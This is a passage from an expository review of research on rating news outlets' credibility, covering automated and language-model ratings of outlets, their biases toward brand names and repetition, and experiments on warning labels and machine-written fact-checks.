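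However, the software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. In the paper's main example, four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. Five reading programs of varying quality read the eight pages and report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so a simple count ends in a tie. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated separately whether a page states a fact and whether the fact is true. Three of the programs mostly agree, so the method gives them more weight. It treats most of the other two programs' "Kenya" reports as misreadings, so the pages that said "USA" keep their good scores.

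"Knowledge-Based Trust", a 2015 paper from Google, rated websites by the accuracy of the factual claims that software extracted from them. It used 2.8 billion claims from more than 2 billion pages, which was enough to score 5.6 million of the 26 million sites. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand, and 85 passed: their claims were correct, relevant to the site's subject and not trivial, and the software had read them correctly. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found accurate sites that few people linked to. It also put 15 popular celebrity gossip sites in the bottom half, though 14 of them were in the top 15% by PageRank. The hand check covered only high scorers, so it can't show how many accurate sites got low scores.

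The method suits news less well. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films could score well by stating for each film that the language is Hindi. The calculation also treats sites as independent, although many copy one another. If the two sites in the example took 1961 from the same mistaken press release, the third site's score would fall even though it was right. In their tests, Dong and colleagues checked facts against Freebase, a public database, and counted a fact as false if Freebase gave a different value, so the first paper to name a newly elected mayor could be marked wrong until the database was updated. Most of what readers argue about, such as whether a policy worked, can't be written as a three-part fact.

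*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of such databases, reports that the underlying collection of facts contributed little to Google's Knowledge Graph because too few of the new facts met the required 99% precision. Tools that verify facts for databases did use the trust calculation.

### Judging an outlet by its appearance

Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, didn't check any facts. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort things from labelled examples, on 1,066 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They grouped the ratings into high (542 outlets), mixed (268) and low (256) factuality. The classifier matched the rating for 65.5% of outlets, with a macro F1 of 0.60. The table shows how well it did with each kind of information alone:

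| Information used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Text of the articles, without headlines | 64.4% |
| Content and existence of a Wikipedia page | 62.3% |
| Existence of a Wikipedia page only | 59.1% |
| Twitter profile | 54.8% |
| Structure of the web address | 53.3% |
| None (always answering "high") | 50.8% |

For the first row, the researchers collected 10 to 100 articles from each site and computed 141 measures, such as readability, emotional language and moral vocabulary. None of these involves checking a statement against evidence. They work as proxies because outlets that are careless with facts tend to differ in other ways too. A fake site may use a lookalike address, such as ABCnews.com.co, or avoid verifying its Twitter account because that would reveal who runs it.

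A careful deceiver can copy most of these features by writing in a sober style, buying a plain web address and opening a Twitter account. A Wikipedia page is harder to get, but 36% of the outlets in the sample didn't have one. A small newspaper that reports accurately on its town council may well have no page, few followers and a free blog address, and would score worse than a well-funded propaganda site. A Wikipedia page can also say that a site is satirical or partisan, so the rating may partly reflect a judgement people have already made. Removing the Wikipedia information reduced the full system's performance more than removing any other kind of information.

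A follow-up by the same group, *What Was Written vs. Who Read It* (2020), added information about outlets' audiences on social media. That raised accuracy to 71.5%, and a 2022 system reached 74.3%, according to Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*.

### Asking a language model

A language model's training text covers most large outlets, so a user can give the model an outlet's name and ask for a rating. Yang and Menczer (2025) tested this with nine models, using Lin and colleagues' collection of expert ratings as the standard. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports that the models' ratings correlated at only about 0.50 with the experts' but at 0.79 with one another's. (Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard correlate at 0.81.) The models therefore seem to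 share errors, probably because they were trained on much the same text. They also tended to rate left-leaning outlets higher. Larger models often declined to rate little-known outlets, which is clearly better in a rating tool than the mistakes smaller models were more likely to make.

For *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models labelled 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable as unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also gave that label to 33% of the reliable ones. At that rate, if four in five outlets were reliable, 57% of GPT-4o mini's warnings would be wrong even if it caught every unreliable outlet. On sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high or low in credibility, the models were right more than 90% of the time. On sites rated medium,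 GPT-4o mini answered "unreliable" 75% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half the time.

To find out whether models that match human ratings reach them in the same way, Loru and colleagues asked the models to justify each rating with keywords. The models gave words like "transparency" and "neutral tone" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. These keywords resemble NewsGuard's criteria, but a NewsGuard analyst finds out who owns a site and whether it corrects its errors, and a homepage seldom shows either. The models can match the analyst's rating without having checked ownership or corrections.

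When asked which words on a homepage had decided their rating, the models listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" among their answers for unreliable sites. All three models also wrongly rated reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable substantially more often than reliable sites of the centre or left. This could happen if the models treat heated political subjects as a warning sign, but the keywords are weak evidence for that because the words a model lists may not be what caused its rating.

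Mujahid and colleagues got better results by asking many specific questions rather than a single broad one. They asked GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each outlet, such as whether foxnews.com is pro-Trump, where it stands on climate change and how credible its reporting is. They then trained a classifier to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's rating from the answers, using 4,192 labelled outlets and holding back a fifth for testing. The classifier reached 80.6% accuracy on three levels of factuality, compared with 57.1% for always answering "high", but it missed 35% of the outlets rated low.

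GPT-3.5 did much worse when asked for the rating directly. It was right 51.0% of the time, and Media Bias/Fact Check gave a "low" rating to only about a quarter of the outlets the model rated "low". So the model had useful information about the outlets but separated high, mixed and low differently from Media Bias/Fact Check. Much of the classifier's advantage probably came from learning where Media Bias/Fact Check set those boundaries.

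Mujahid and colleagues also used human fact-checkers' criteria, but only for political lean. They gave GPT-3.5 Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left-wing and right-wing positions in 16 policy areas, from abortion to taxes. Classifiers trained on the answers sorted outlets into left, centre and right with up to 93.5% accuracy, compared with about 90% using the researchers' own questions. This doesn't show that expert criteria would help a model judge an outlet's factual accuracy. It is also much easier to learn an outlet's politics from other people's descriptions than to learn its error rate that way.

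None of the 18 questions required the model to read an article. In a separate test, the researchers gave several models summaries of five recent articles from each outlet. The best model, Llama 3 70B, scored 68%, compared with 56.5% when given only the outlet's name. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the published scores imply that the test with summaries covered only 100 outlets, about a third in each category.

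### Rating outlets with their names hidden

The system in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* rates outlets using only the text and dates of their articles, without the outlet's name. It rates each article for factual accuracy, bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines, and gives recent articles extra weight. The researchers tested it on 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, split equally between high, medium and low credibility on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale. It matched 88.4% of the outlet ratings, compared with 83.4% without the extra weight for recent articles.

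In a harder test, the researchers trained the system on the other outlets and ran it on 60 whose articles had all appeared after the release of its language model, Llama 3.3. Half of these outlets were entirely new. The system rated 55 of the 60 correctly, or 92%, while GPT-5.5, a much newer model, scored 55.7% from memory. With only 60 outlets, the system's true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 82% to 96%, but even 82% is far above GPT-5.5's score.

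This is good evidence that articles can reveal an outlet's quality without its reputation. However, the comparison favors the system, because it had learned Media Bias/Fact Check's standards from examples and GPT-5.5 hadn't. In the main test, GPT-5.5 also got up to five articles from each outlet and scored only 58.9%. Reading a few articles evidently isn't enough without some combination of evidence searches, a larger sample and training on the ratings.

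The share of articles judged factual mattered most to the system's decisions, followed by the share free of propaganda. Page design made no difference. The system's mistakes came mainly from small samples. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News's credibility as low, but the system rated it high because the collection contained only one Fox article, which happened to be neutral and accurate. Another outlet, act.tv, had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The system gives each article a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of years between it and the newest article. Each 2016 article therefore had a tenth of the weight of the 2025 article, which made up 71% of the total. The system misjudged the 2025 article, which raised the outlet's rating from medium to high.

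In the part of the test the researchers examined, no outlet with eight or more articles got the wrong rating. Eight articles might contain 120 claims, which is enough to sort outlets into three broad groups but far too few to rank the good ones against each other.

### How much the name counts

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) kept the article the same and changed only the outlet's name. They put different mastheads on screenshots of articles about subjects such as a reservoir and a railway, then asked models that can read images whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave "yes" a probability of about 99.8% under the New York Times's name and 1% under the National Enquirer's. Across the eight outlets, its preferences correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though with so few outlets the true correlation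 could be much lower.

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records, the other using anonymous sources and sensational language. The badly sourced version got "yes" with a probability of about 83% under a reputable outlet's name, compared with 27% for the well-sourced version under a disreputable one. Overall, the name counted 1.8 times as much as the sourcing, and it outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models. The model could tell the versions apart. When they asked it whether an article cited specific named sources, the outlet's name made almost no difference to its answer.

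The main question was about the source, so the model had some reason to consider the outlet's name. The effect appeared with all five wordings, but its size varied. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%.

To find out where the effect arises, Liao and Cao copied the model's internal activity from a run with one masthead into a run with another. Copying it from the early layers, or stages of calculation, changed almost nothing. The first outlet's reputation began to carry over when they copied activity from about two-thirds of the way through. This fits the idea that the model retrieves stored information about the brand and uses it in its answer. A web address or logo also triggered this retrieval, but the author's name had very little effect. Models may therefore have little stored information to use when asked to rate individual journalists.

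*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects with text. The researchers gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed the choices noticeably, and the models chose right-leaning stories more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the skew and sometimes made it worse.

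That last result seems to conflict with Liao and Cao's 89%, but the models, tasks and instructions all differed. Unlike "don't be biased", "judge by the evidence" gives a model something else to rely on.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the sources and the facts so that the reputations of real outlets would not affect the results. They showed 13 open models two conflicting tables about, for example, a fictional person or building, and asked which value was right. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. But when the researchers repeated a social media account's table, with no new source or evidence, the models switched from the government's answer to the account's. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition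 on one small model by up to 79%. Without such a remedy, the Pravda network, which publishes many copies of the same material, could gain more from repetition than it loses from its bad reputation.

### Outlets with no reputation to recall

Ratings from memory are worst for outlets that few people have written about. Mujahid and colleagues found more errors on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* tested their method on a different set of 300 outlets, and most of the errors on factuality were among the 30 new ones. From memory, a model can't distinguish an honest start-up from a fake site set up last week. Ratings would be especially useful for these outlets because readers don't know them either. Ratings from memory can also be out of date. An outlet that gets worse under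 a new owner may keep its old rating until people have written about the decline and a company has trained a new model on what they wrote.

The evidence on local news is more mixed. In Loru and colleagues' study, two of the models cited "local news" as a sign of reliability, and most of Schuster and colleagues' models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject. Models seem to favour local papers as a type but have little information about any particular one. That preference would help a fake paper with a local name, such as the Denver Guardian, as much as a real one.

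Nearly all the outlets in these studies publish in English. Liao and Cao translated their articles into Chinese and Spanish and got almost the same results, but they kept the British and American mastheads. Models likely do worse on a Bulgarian or Indonesian newspaper, because they have probably read less about it, but how much worse is unknown.

### From an outlet to one of its articles

Even a perfect outlet rating is only an average over the outlet's articles. Suppose 2% of a large newspaper's articles are false, compared with 30% of a dubious website's. If a program flags every article on the website and none in the newspaper, 70% of its flags are wrong. It also misses all of the newspaper's false articles. If the newspaper publishes 500 articles a day and the website 20, the program misses 10 false articles a day and catches 6.

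The rating is more useful as a starting point. Suppose an article relies on an anonymous source for a startling claim, and this warning sign is five times as common in false articles as in true ones. The chance that the article is false rises from 2% to 9% if it comes from the newspaper, and from 30% to 68% if it comes from the website. The outlet's record makes a big difference, but a reader would still have to check the claim.

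Baly and colleagues observed in 2018 that most work on detecting fake news gave every article its outlet's label. They accepted this for training a program but called it "problematic" for testing one. If every article on the dubious website counts as false, a program can get a perfect score by recognising the site's house style, even if it can't tell the 30% of articles that are false from the 70% that are true. People would have to check the articles one by one to discover this failure.

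## Experiments with ratings and warning labels

An accurate rating may have no effect on readers, because they may not notice it or may never visit the sites it warns about. The experiments below mostly use correct labels, so they show roughly the largest benefit a rating could have for readers.

### NewsGuard in ordinary use

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of an outlet rating in daily use. In May and June 2020, the researchers surveyed 3,862 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, and offered a randomly selected group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension marked links in search results and social media feeds with a green shield for sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, such as CNN and Fox News, and a red shield for sites it rated unreliable, such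 as Gateway Pundit and Daily Kos. About three weeks later, 3,337 participants answered a second survey. The researchers also had records of the websites that 968 people visited on their computers.

On average, the extension had no measurable effect. People offered it visited unreliable sites about as often as everyone else, and the average NewsGuard score of the news they read did not rise. Every estimate was below 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), and the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.09. Participants also judged ten widely circulated statements about Black Lives Matter and COVID-19, six of them false. The effect on those beliefs was below 0.03 standard deviations, and trust in the media didn't change either.

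The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people installed the extension. In one passage, 95% of the treatment group passed a check straight after the offer, but a later one puts installation at 57% among those who finished both surveys. The rate matters because the comparison includes people who ignored the offer, which dilutes any effect. Even at 57%, an estimate of 0.08 would mean an effect of only 0.14 among people who installed the extension (0.08 ÷ 0.57), and the researchers call anything under 0.2 negligible.

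Most participants had little room to improve their choice of news. Their news scored an average of 87.6 out of 100 before the experiment, and more than 65% of them had visited no unreliable sites in the preceding weeks. Suppose 1% of a typical person's news visits go to sites that score 30, the rest go to sites that score 88, and red shields prevent a quarter of the bad visits. The average score would rise by about 0.15 points, too little for a study of this size to detect. So the null result doesn't show that the shields fail to influence people who see them.

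The tenth of participants with the worst news diets did seem to improve. Their average score rose by 5.4% while the extension was working, and by 8.6% in the first two weeks of July, after NewsGuard had started charging and the free shields had lost their colours. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these people gradually learned which sites to avoid. But the group contains only about 97 people, including those who were never offered the extension, and the researchers looked for this effect only after the main results showed none. If the shields did nothing, ten independent tests would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, though the true risk was lower because the groups overlapped. The larger effect after the treatment stopped could be learning, but it could also be noise. Older people, Republicans and people with poor digital skills, who are all more likely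 to read unreliable news, showed no improvement.

NewsGuard's extension now displays numerical scores for more than 13,000 sites, up from about 5,000 rated sites in 2020. NewsGuard also rates the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A number may be harder to ignore than a coloured shield, but it still can't help people who rarely come across a bad site.

### Labels in survey experiments

Labels look far more effective in surveys. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that warnings reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, though the size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content. The strongest evidence comes from their later paper, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), which pools 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants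 saw 12 to 36 true and false headlines and either rated their accuracy or said how likely they were to share them. A randomly chosen group saw a fact-checker's warning on most of the false headlines.

The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so a belief rating of 30 out of 100 would fall to about 22. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

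The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of the research, lists several possible reasons why people act on warnings from fact-checkers they distrust. Some people may accept that fact-checkers are competent but object to how they choose what to check, an objection Uscinski and Butler also raised. Others may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show loyalty to their party. A warning may also prompt people to look again at a headline that was implausible all along. The experiments don't show which reason matters most.

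In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers reduced false beliefs whichever side the fact-checkers were on. Among conservatives, warnings from fact-checkers on the opposing side worked particularly well.

Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023), in *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, tested ratings closer to NewsGuard's. They asked 1,627 Americans how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no ratings. The other two groups saw the source's trustworthiness rated from one to five stars on half of the headlines. The ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers for one group and from 970 ordinary people for the other.

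On a scale from 0 to 1, the fact-checkers' stars reduced willingness to share false headlines by 0.084, and the ordinary people's stars by 0.042. Neither had a measurable effect on true headlines. The stars therefore improved discernment, which here means how much more willing people are to share true items than false ones. (In studies of belief, it means how much more they believe true items than false ones.)

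The choice of headlines made the star ratings unusually helpful. All the false headlines came from seven sites known for fabricating or distorting news, and all the true ones came from highly reliable outlets, so no true story had a low rating. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how much a low rating would discourage people from sharing a dubious site's true articles.

Some survey experiments find that labels have no effect. In *Examining the effectiveness of social media warning labels* (2024), two kinds of Twitter label had no direct effect on how credible people found a false post about immigration or on whether they intended to share it. A 2026 evidence synthesis posted by the Social Science Research Council found that labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but the results varied so much that it advises against relying on labels alone. The wording probably explains some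 of the variation. *Reducing Misinformation Credibility* (Mena, 2025) found that adding an explanation may strengthen a warning on a false post that otherwise looks credible.

### Why surveys and browsers give different answers

Survey participants can hardly miss a label, because they answer a question about each headline in a list where most of the false ones carry warnings. NewsGuard's users, by contrast, had to notice a small shield while they were looking for something else. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, one of the main places where the shields appeared, and the researchers had no record of which shields anyone saw.

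A correction may affect people even if they don't read it. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. Some also saw a fact-check, while others could choose whether to view one. Both groups shared the statements on their own Facebook pages about 45% less. But the offer of a fact-check was harder to overlook than a shield at the edge of a search result, and may have made people suspect that something was wrong with the statement.

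The studies also measured different things. In a labelling experiment, participants judge the headline that carries the warning, usually within seconds. Aslett and colleagues asked participants about claims they might have come across anywhere. Three weeks of seeing red shields were unlikely to change those answers much, because a shield on a website doesn't show that a particular claim about COVID-19 is false.

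Celadin and colleagues suggest that sharing is easier to influence than reading, because people often share without much thought. Sharing is also public, unlike reading, so a person who ignores a warning risks embarrassment. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that sharing is easier to change than belief. Martel and Rand found similar effects on both. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on posts with AI-made images reduced belief in the posts' claims (by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments) more than willingness to share the posts (by 0.15 and 0.11).

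Survey answers may also exaggerate the effects, because people who see a warning on a headline and are then asked about its accuracy can guess which answer the researchers expect. On a mock social network, researchers can observe clicks and shares instead of stated intentions, but participants still know they are in an experiment, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out.

Evidence from Facebook suggests a smaller effect. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) worked with Agence France-Presse, a news agency that checks stories for Facebook. They recorded the stories its fact-checkers proposed at daily meetings from December 2021 to June 2023, and studied how circulation changed when the agency published a fact-check. Fact-checking reduced the circulation of false stories by about 8%. This reduction came entirely from stories rated "False",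 so milder ratings apparently had no effect. Deletions of posts more than doubled after a fact-check, and users whose posts appeared in the checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

The agency chose which stories to check, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. The 8% also includes more than the label's effect on readers, since Facebook's software can limit the reach of posts that fact-checkers reject. The news site Indicator, whose writer helped to start the programme, reports that users' own behaviour may account for part of the reduction, and the deletions support that.

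An 8% reduction on Facebook and a 25% reduction in surveys are compatible. A label that cut sharing by a quarter would reduce a story's total circulation by only about 8% if it arrived after two-thirds of the sharing had happened. A leaked company email from 2017 indicated that, in Facebook's early programme, a label took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers had disputed a story.

### What readers make of a missing label

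During such a delay, a false story circulates without a warning while other false stories have one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that this can make the unlabelled story more convincing, because some readers assume that fact-checkers have checked it and found nothing wrong.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief in the labelled headlines was 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no labels. But average belief in the first group's other six false headlines was 0.229. The differences are tiny, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the label.

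The second study used a red "FALSE" stamp that nobody could overlook, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group saw "TRUE" stamps as well:

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

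When "FALSE" stamps were the only labels, willingness to share fell by 13.7 percentage points for stamped false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unstamped ones. If those effects held everywhere, labels would do more harm than good unless fact-checkers caught at least 32% of false headlines (6.4 ÷ 20.1). Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about a third, though the averages from their first study imply 21%. Fact-checkers probably catch far less than 21% of false headlines.

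However, the effects probably wouldn't hold everywhere. The researchers told participants in the second study that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. Twelve of the sixteen false headlines carried stamps, which left sixteen true headlines and four false ones unstamped. An unstamped headline was therefore 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% for headlines overall, and participants were right to trust it more. If fact-checkers had caught only one false headline in a hundred, an unstamped headline would have been just 50.3% likely to be true. Readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers examine could therefore trust unlabelled headlines too much. In the first study, which didn't tell participants how many headlines had been checked, 21.5% of those asked thought that somebody had checked and verified the unlabelled ones.

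Stamping true headlines too removed the problem, because a missing stamp then clearly meant that nobody had checked. It also made people slightly less willing to share unstamped false headlines than they were without any stamps. Celadin and colleagues got a similar result with stars, which also appeared on both good and bad sources. Willingness to share unrated false headlines fell by 0.064 when fact-checkers gave the stars and by 0.035 when ordinary people did. The researchers think the stars reminded people to consider accuracy in general.

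An outlet rating, or a program that rates every article, can therefore largely avoid the implied truth effect by labelling good outlets or articles as well as bad ones. However, this may harm outlets without a rating. In the table, the share of people who would consider sharing an unstamped true headline fell from 40.9% to 35.2% once other true headlines had stamps. Celadin and colleagues found no significant drop for unrated true headlines, so the size of this harm is uncertain.

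### Doubting true news

Warnings can also make people doubt true news. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants read two posts on a mock Facebook page, which contained fact-checks, tips for spotting bad news, or news coverage about misinformation, depending on the participant's group. They then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale.

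Experiments on warnings need to include true statements as well as false ones. Suppose a reader's average belief is 70 out of 100 for true stories and 40 for false ones, and a warning about fake news lowers these to 60 and 30. Belief in false stories has dropped by a quarter, but the reader's discernment hasn't improved, because the gap between true and false stories is still 30 points.

The reader may even be worse off. If 98 of 100 stories are true, the reader's belief is on average 30.2 points from the truth before the warning (98 true stories at 30 points too low and two false ones at 40 too high) and 39.8 points after it. At that ratio, a warning that lowers belief in every true story by one point has to lower belief in every false one by 49 points to keep the average error the same. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though one false story about a medicine could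 do more damage than mild doubt about fifty true ones. Still, a study that presents equal numbers of true and false headlines will make a warning look more useful than it would be in an ordinary news feed.

As in the example, ordinary news coverage of misinformation in the United States lowered belief in the false statements by 0.142 points and in the true ones by 0.125, so discernment barely changed. In Poland, the same kind of coverage made discernment worse. Fact-checks did better. Both versions improved discernment in the United States, and the one that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered belief in the false statements by 0.352 points and in the true ones by only 0.106. Neither version improved discernment significantly in Poland, and nothing had a significant effect in Hong Kong. *Author Correction* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) later added Facebook's parent company,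 Meta, as a funder in the paper's disclosure of competing interests.

The study is only indirect evidence about labels, because these posts weren't ratings and the statements participants judged had no labels. It does suggest that a specific correction causes less doubt about true information than general talk about misinformation does. An outlet's rating falls between the two, since a low score casts doubt on the outlet's true stories as well as its false ones.

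Readers don't seem to need much more scepticism. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people, when asked, rate true news as much more accurate than false news, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. They were slightly more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one. Fact-checkers had already refuted the false stories in these studies, and newer or subtler ones may be harder to recognise.

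The doubt may not last. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, both the increased scepticism and the benefits had disappeared. But seeing labels every day would constantly renew both effects, which an experiment with two posts can't reproduce.

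## Experiments with machine-written fact-checks and conversations

The labels in the experiments so far were nearly always right, but a machine's verdict is sometimes wrong and often non-committal. A reader who follows it can therefore end up with less accurate beliefs than one who ignores it.

### ChatGPT's fact-checks in 2023

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans who resembled the national population. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured one party and half the other. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Both sets of participants included four groups. One saw only the headlines, the second also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, the third could click to see those fact-checks,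 and the fourth saw fact-checks by people.

The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true, and sorted its answers:

| ChatGPT's answer | True headlines | False headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its answers did not make readers better on average at telling true headlines from false ones. This ability, called discernment, was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see the answers than among those who saw only headlines. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could reasonably be anything from a 10-point loss to a 1-point gain. The effects on sharing were below one point.

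The average does not show the harm that some answers did. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Its unsure answers often included phrases such as "It is possible that", which readers could take as mild support. The four mislabelled headlines lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points (12.75 × 4 ÷ 20), and the two unsure answers raised average belief in false ones by about 0.9 (9.12 × 2 ÷ 20). These six of the 40 answers account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, and a result that depends on two headlines may not hold for others.

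Caution about true headlines can also lower discernment. Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, which is a discernment of 40 points. Suppose also that the verdict "false" removes a fifth of their belief in a headline, "unsure" removes a tenth, and "true" removes a fifth of their doubt. With ChatGPT's record, average belief changes as follows:

true headlines: 0.15 × 6 − 0.65 × 7 − 0.20 × 14 = −6.45 points

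false headlines: −0.90 × 6 − 0.10 × 3 = −5.70 points

Discernment falls slightly, to 39.25 points, because readers believed the true headlines more to begin with, so their belief in them could fall further. If ChatGPT had been unsure about the four headlines it mislabelled, discernment would have risen, but only by 0.65 points. On a site where 98% of articles are true, ChatGPT's actual performance would leave these readers' beliefs about 6 points further from the truth on average.

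The human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. This doesn't show that readers prefer human checkers, because those fact-checks opened with a clear statement that the claim was true or false, whereas ChatGPT was unsure about most true headlines. The researchers also added the human fact-check group a year after the other groups, at reviewers' request.

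When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, they looked at slightly more than half. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline when they had looked at the answer, even if ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. The answers probably didn't cause this. People may have checked the headlines they already found convincing, then ignored the verdict. A browser add-on that shows its verdict only after a click would have the same problem.

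### What a better model changes

ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and its record on true headlines was unusually poor. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with GPT-5.1, which searched the web and judged each headline true, false or unverifiable. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot's accuracy varied with its political configuration and the experiment, from 80% to 91% on true headlines and from 85% to 91% on false ones.

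The table shows the average change in trust:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Because most verdicts were right, trust generally moved in the right direction. But a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. Based on the first experiment's figures, and leaving aside unverifiable headlines, a chatbot would have to be right about more than 51% of true headlines to increase trust in them on average (0.96 ÷ 1.89). GPT-5.1 was well above that level, but only three of ChatGPT 3.5's seven definite verdicts on true headlines were right.

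These results probably show GPT-5.1 at its best. The researchers told it to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites, so it could often look up the answer. No participants rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so some of the change may reflect their guesses about what the researchers wanted. The verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 in the first experiment but raised it by 0.19 in the second. It lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised belief in them, so the wording of an uncertain verdict may matter a good deal.

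He and his colleagues had also made one chatbot left-leaning and the other right-leaning by restricting their news sources and telling them which principles to convey. The slant made surprisingly little difference. People mostly followed even a chatbot from the other side, though its correct verdicts raised their trust less when a true headline was also bad for their own side. When participants in the second experiment could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one.

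### Do explanations expose a wrong verdict?

Explanations with sources don't reliably protect readers from a chatbot's wrong verdicts. In He and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots nearly always gave reasons and at least three sources, and participants could ask as many questions as they liked, but wrong verdicts still changed how much they trusted the headlines. The explanations may have helped a little. Trust rose less when the chatbot wrongly endorsed a false headline than it fell when the chatbot wrongly rejected a true one, perhaps because some people noticed that the evidence didn't support the verdict. The false headlines may also have simply been hard to believe. Every participant received explanations, so the experiments can't show how many more people would have been misled by verdicts without them.

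Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, cite earlier studies in which people followed a machine's wrong answers, and explanations didn't consistently prevent this. Some explanations made people defer more by making the answer look authoritative. A paper by He and colleagues cites evidence that extra detail makes a fact-check more persuasive, which is useful only when the fact-check is right.

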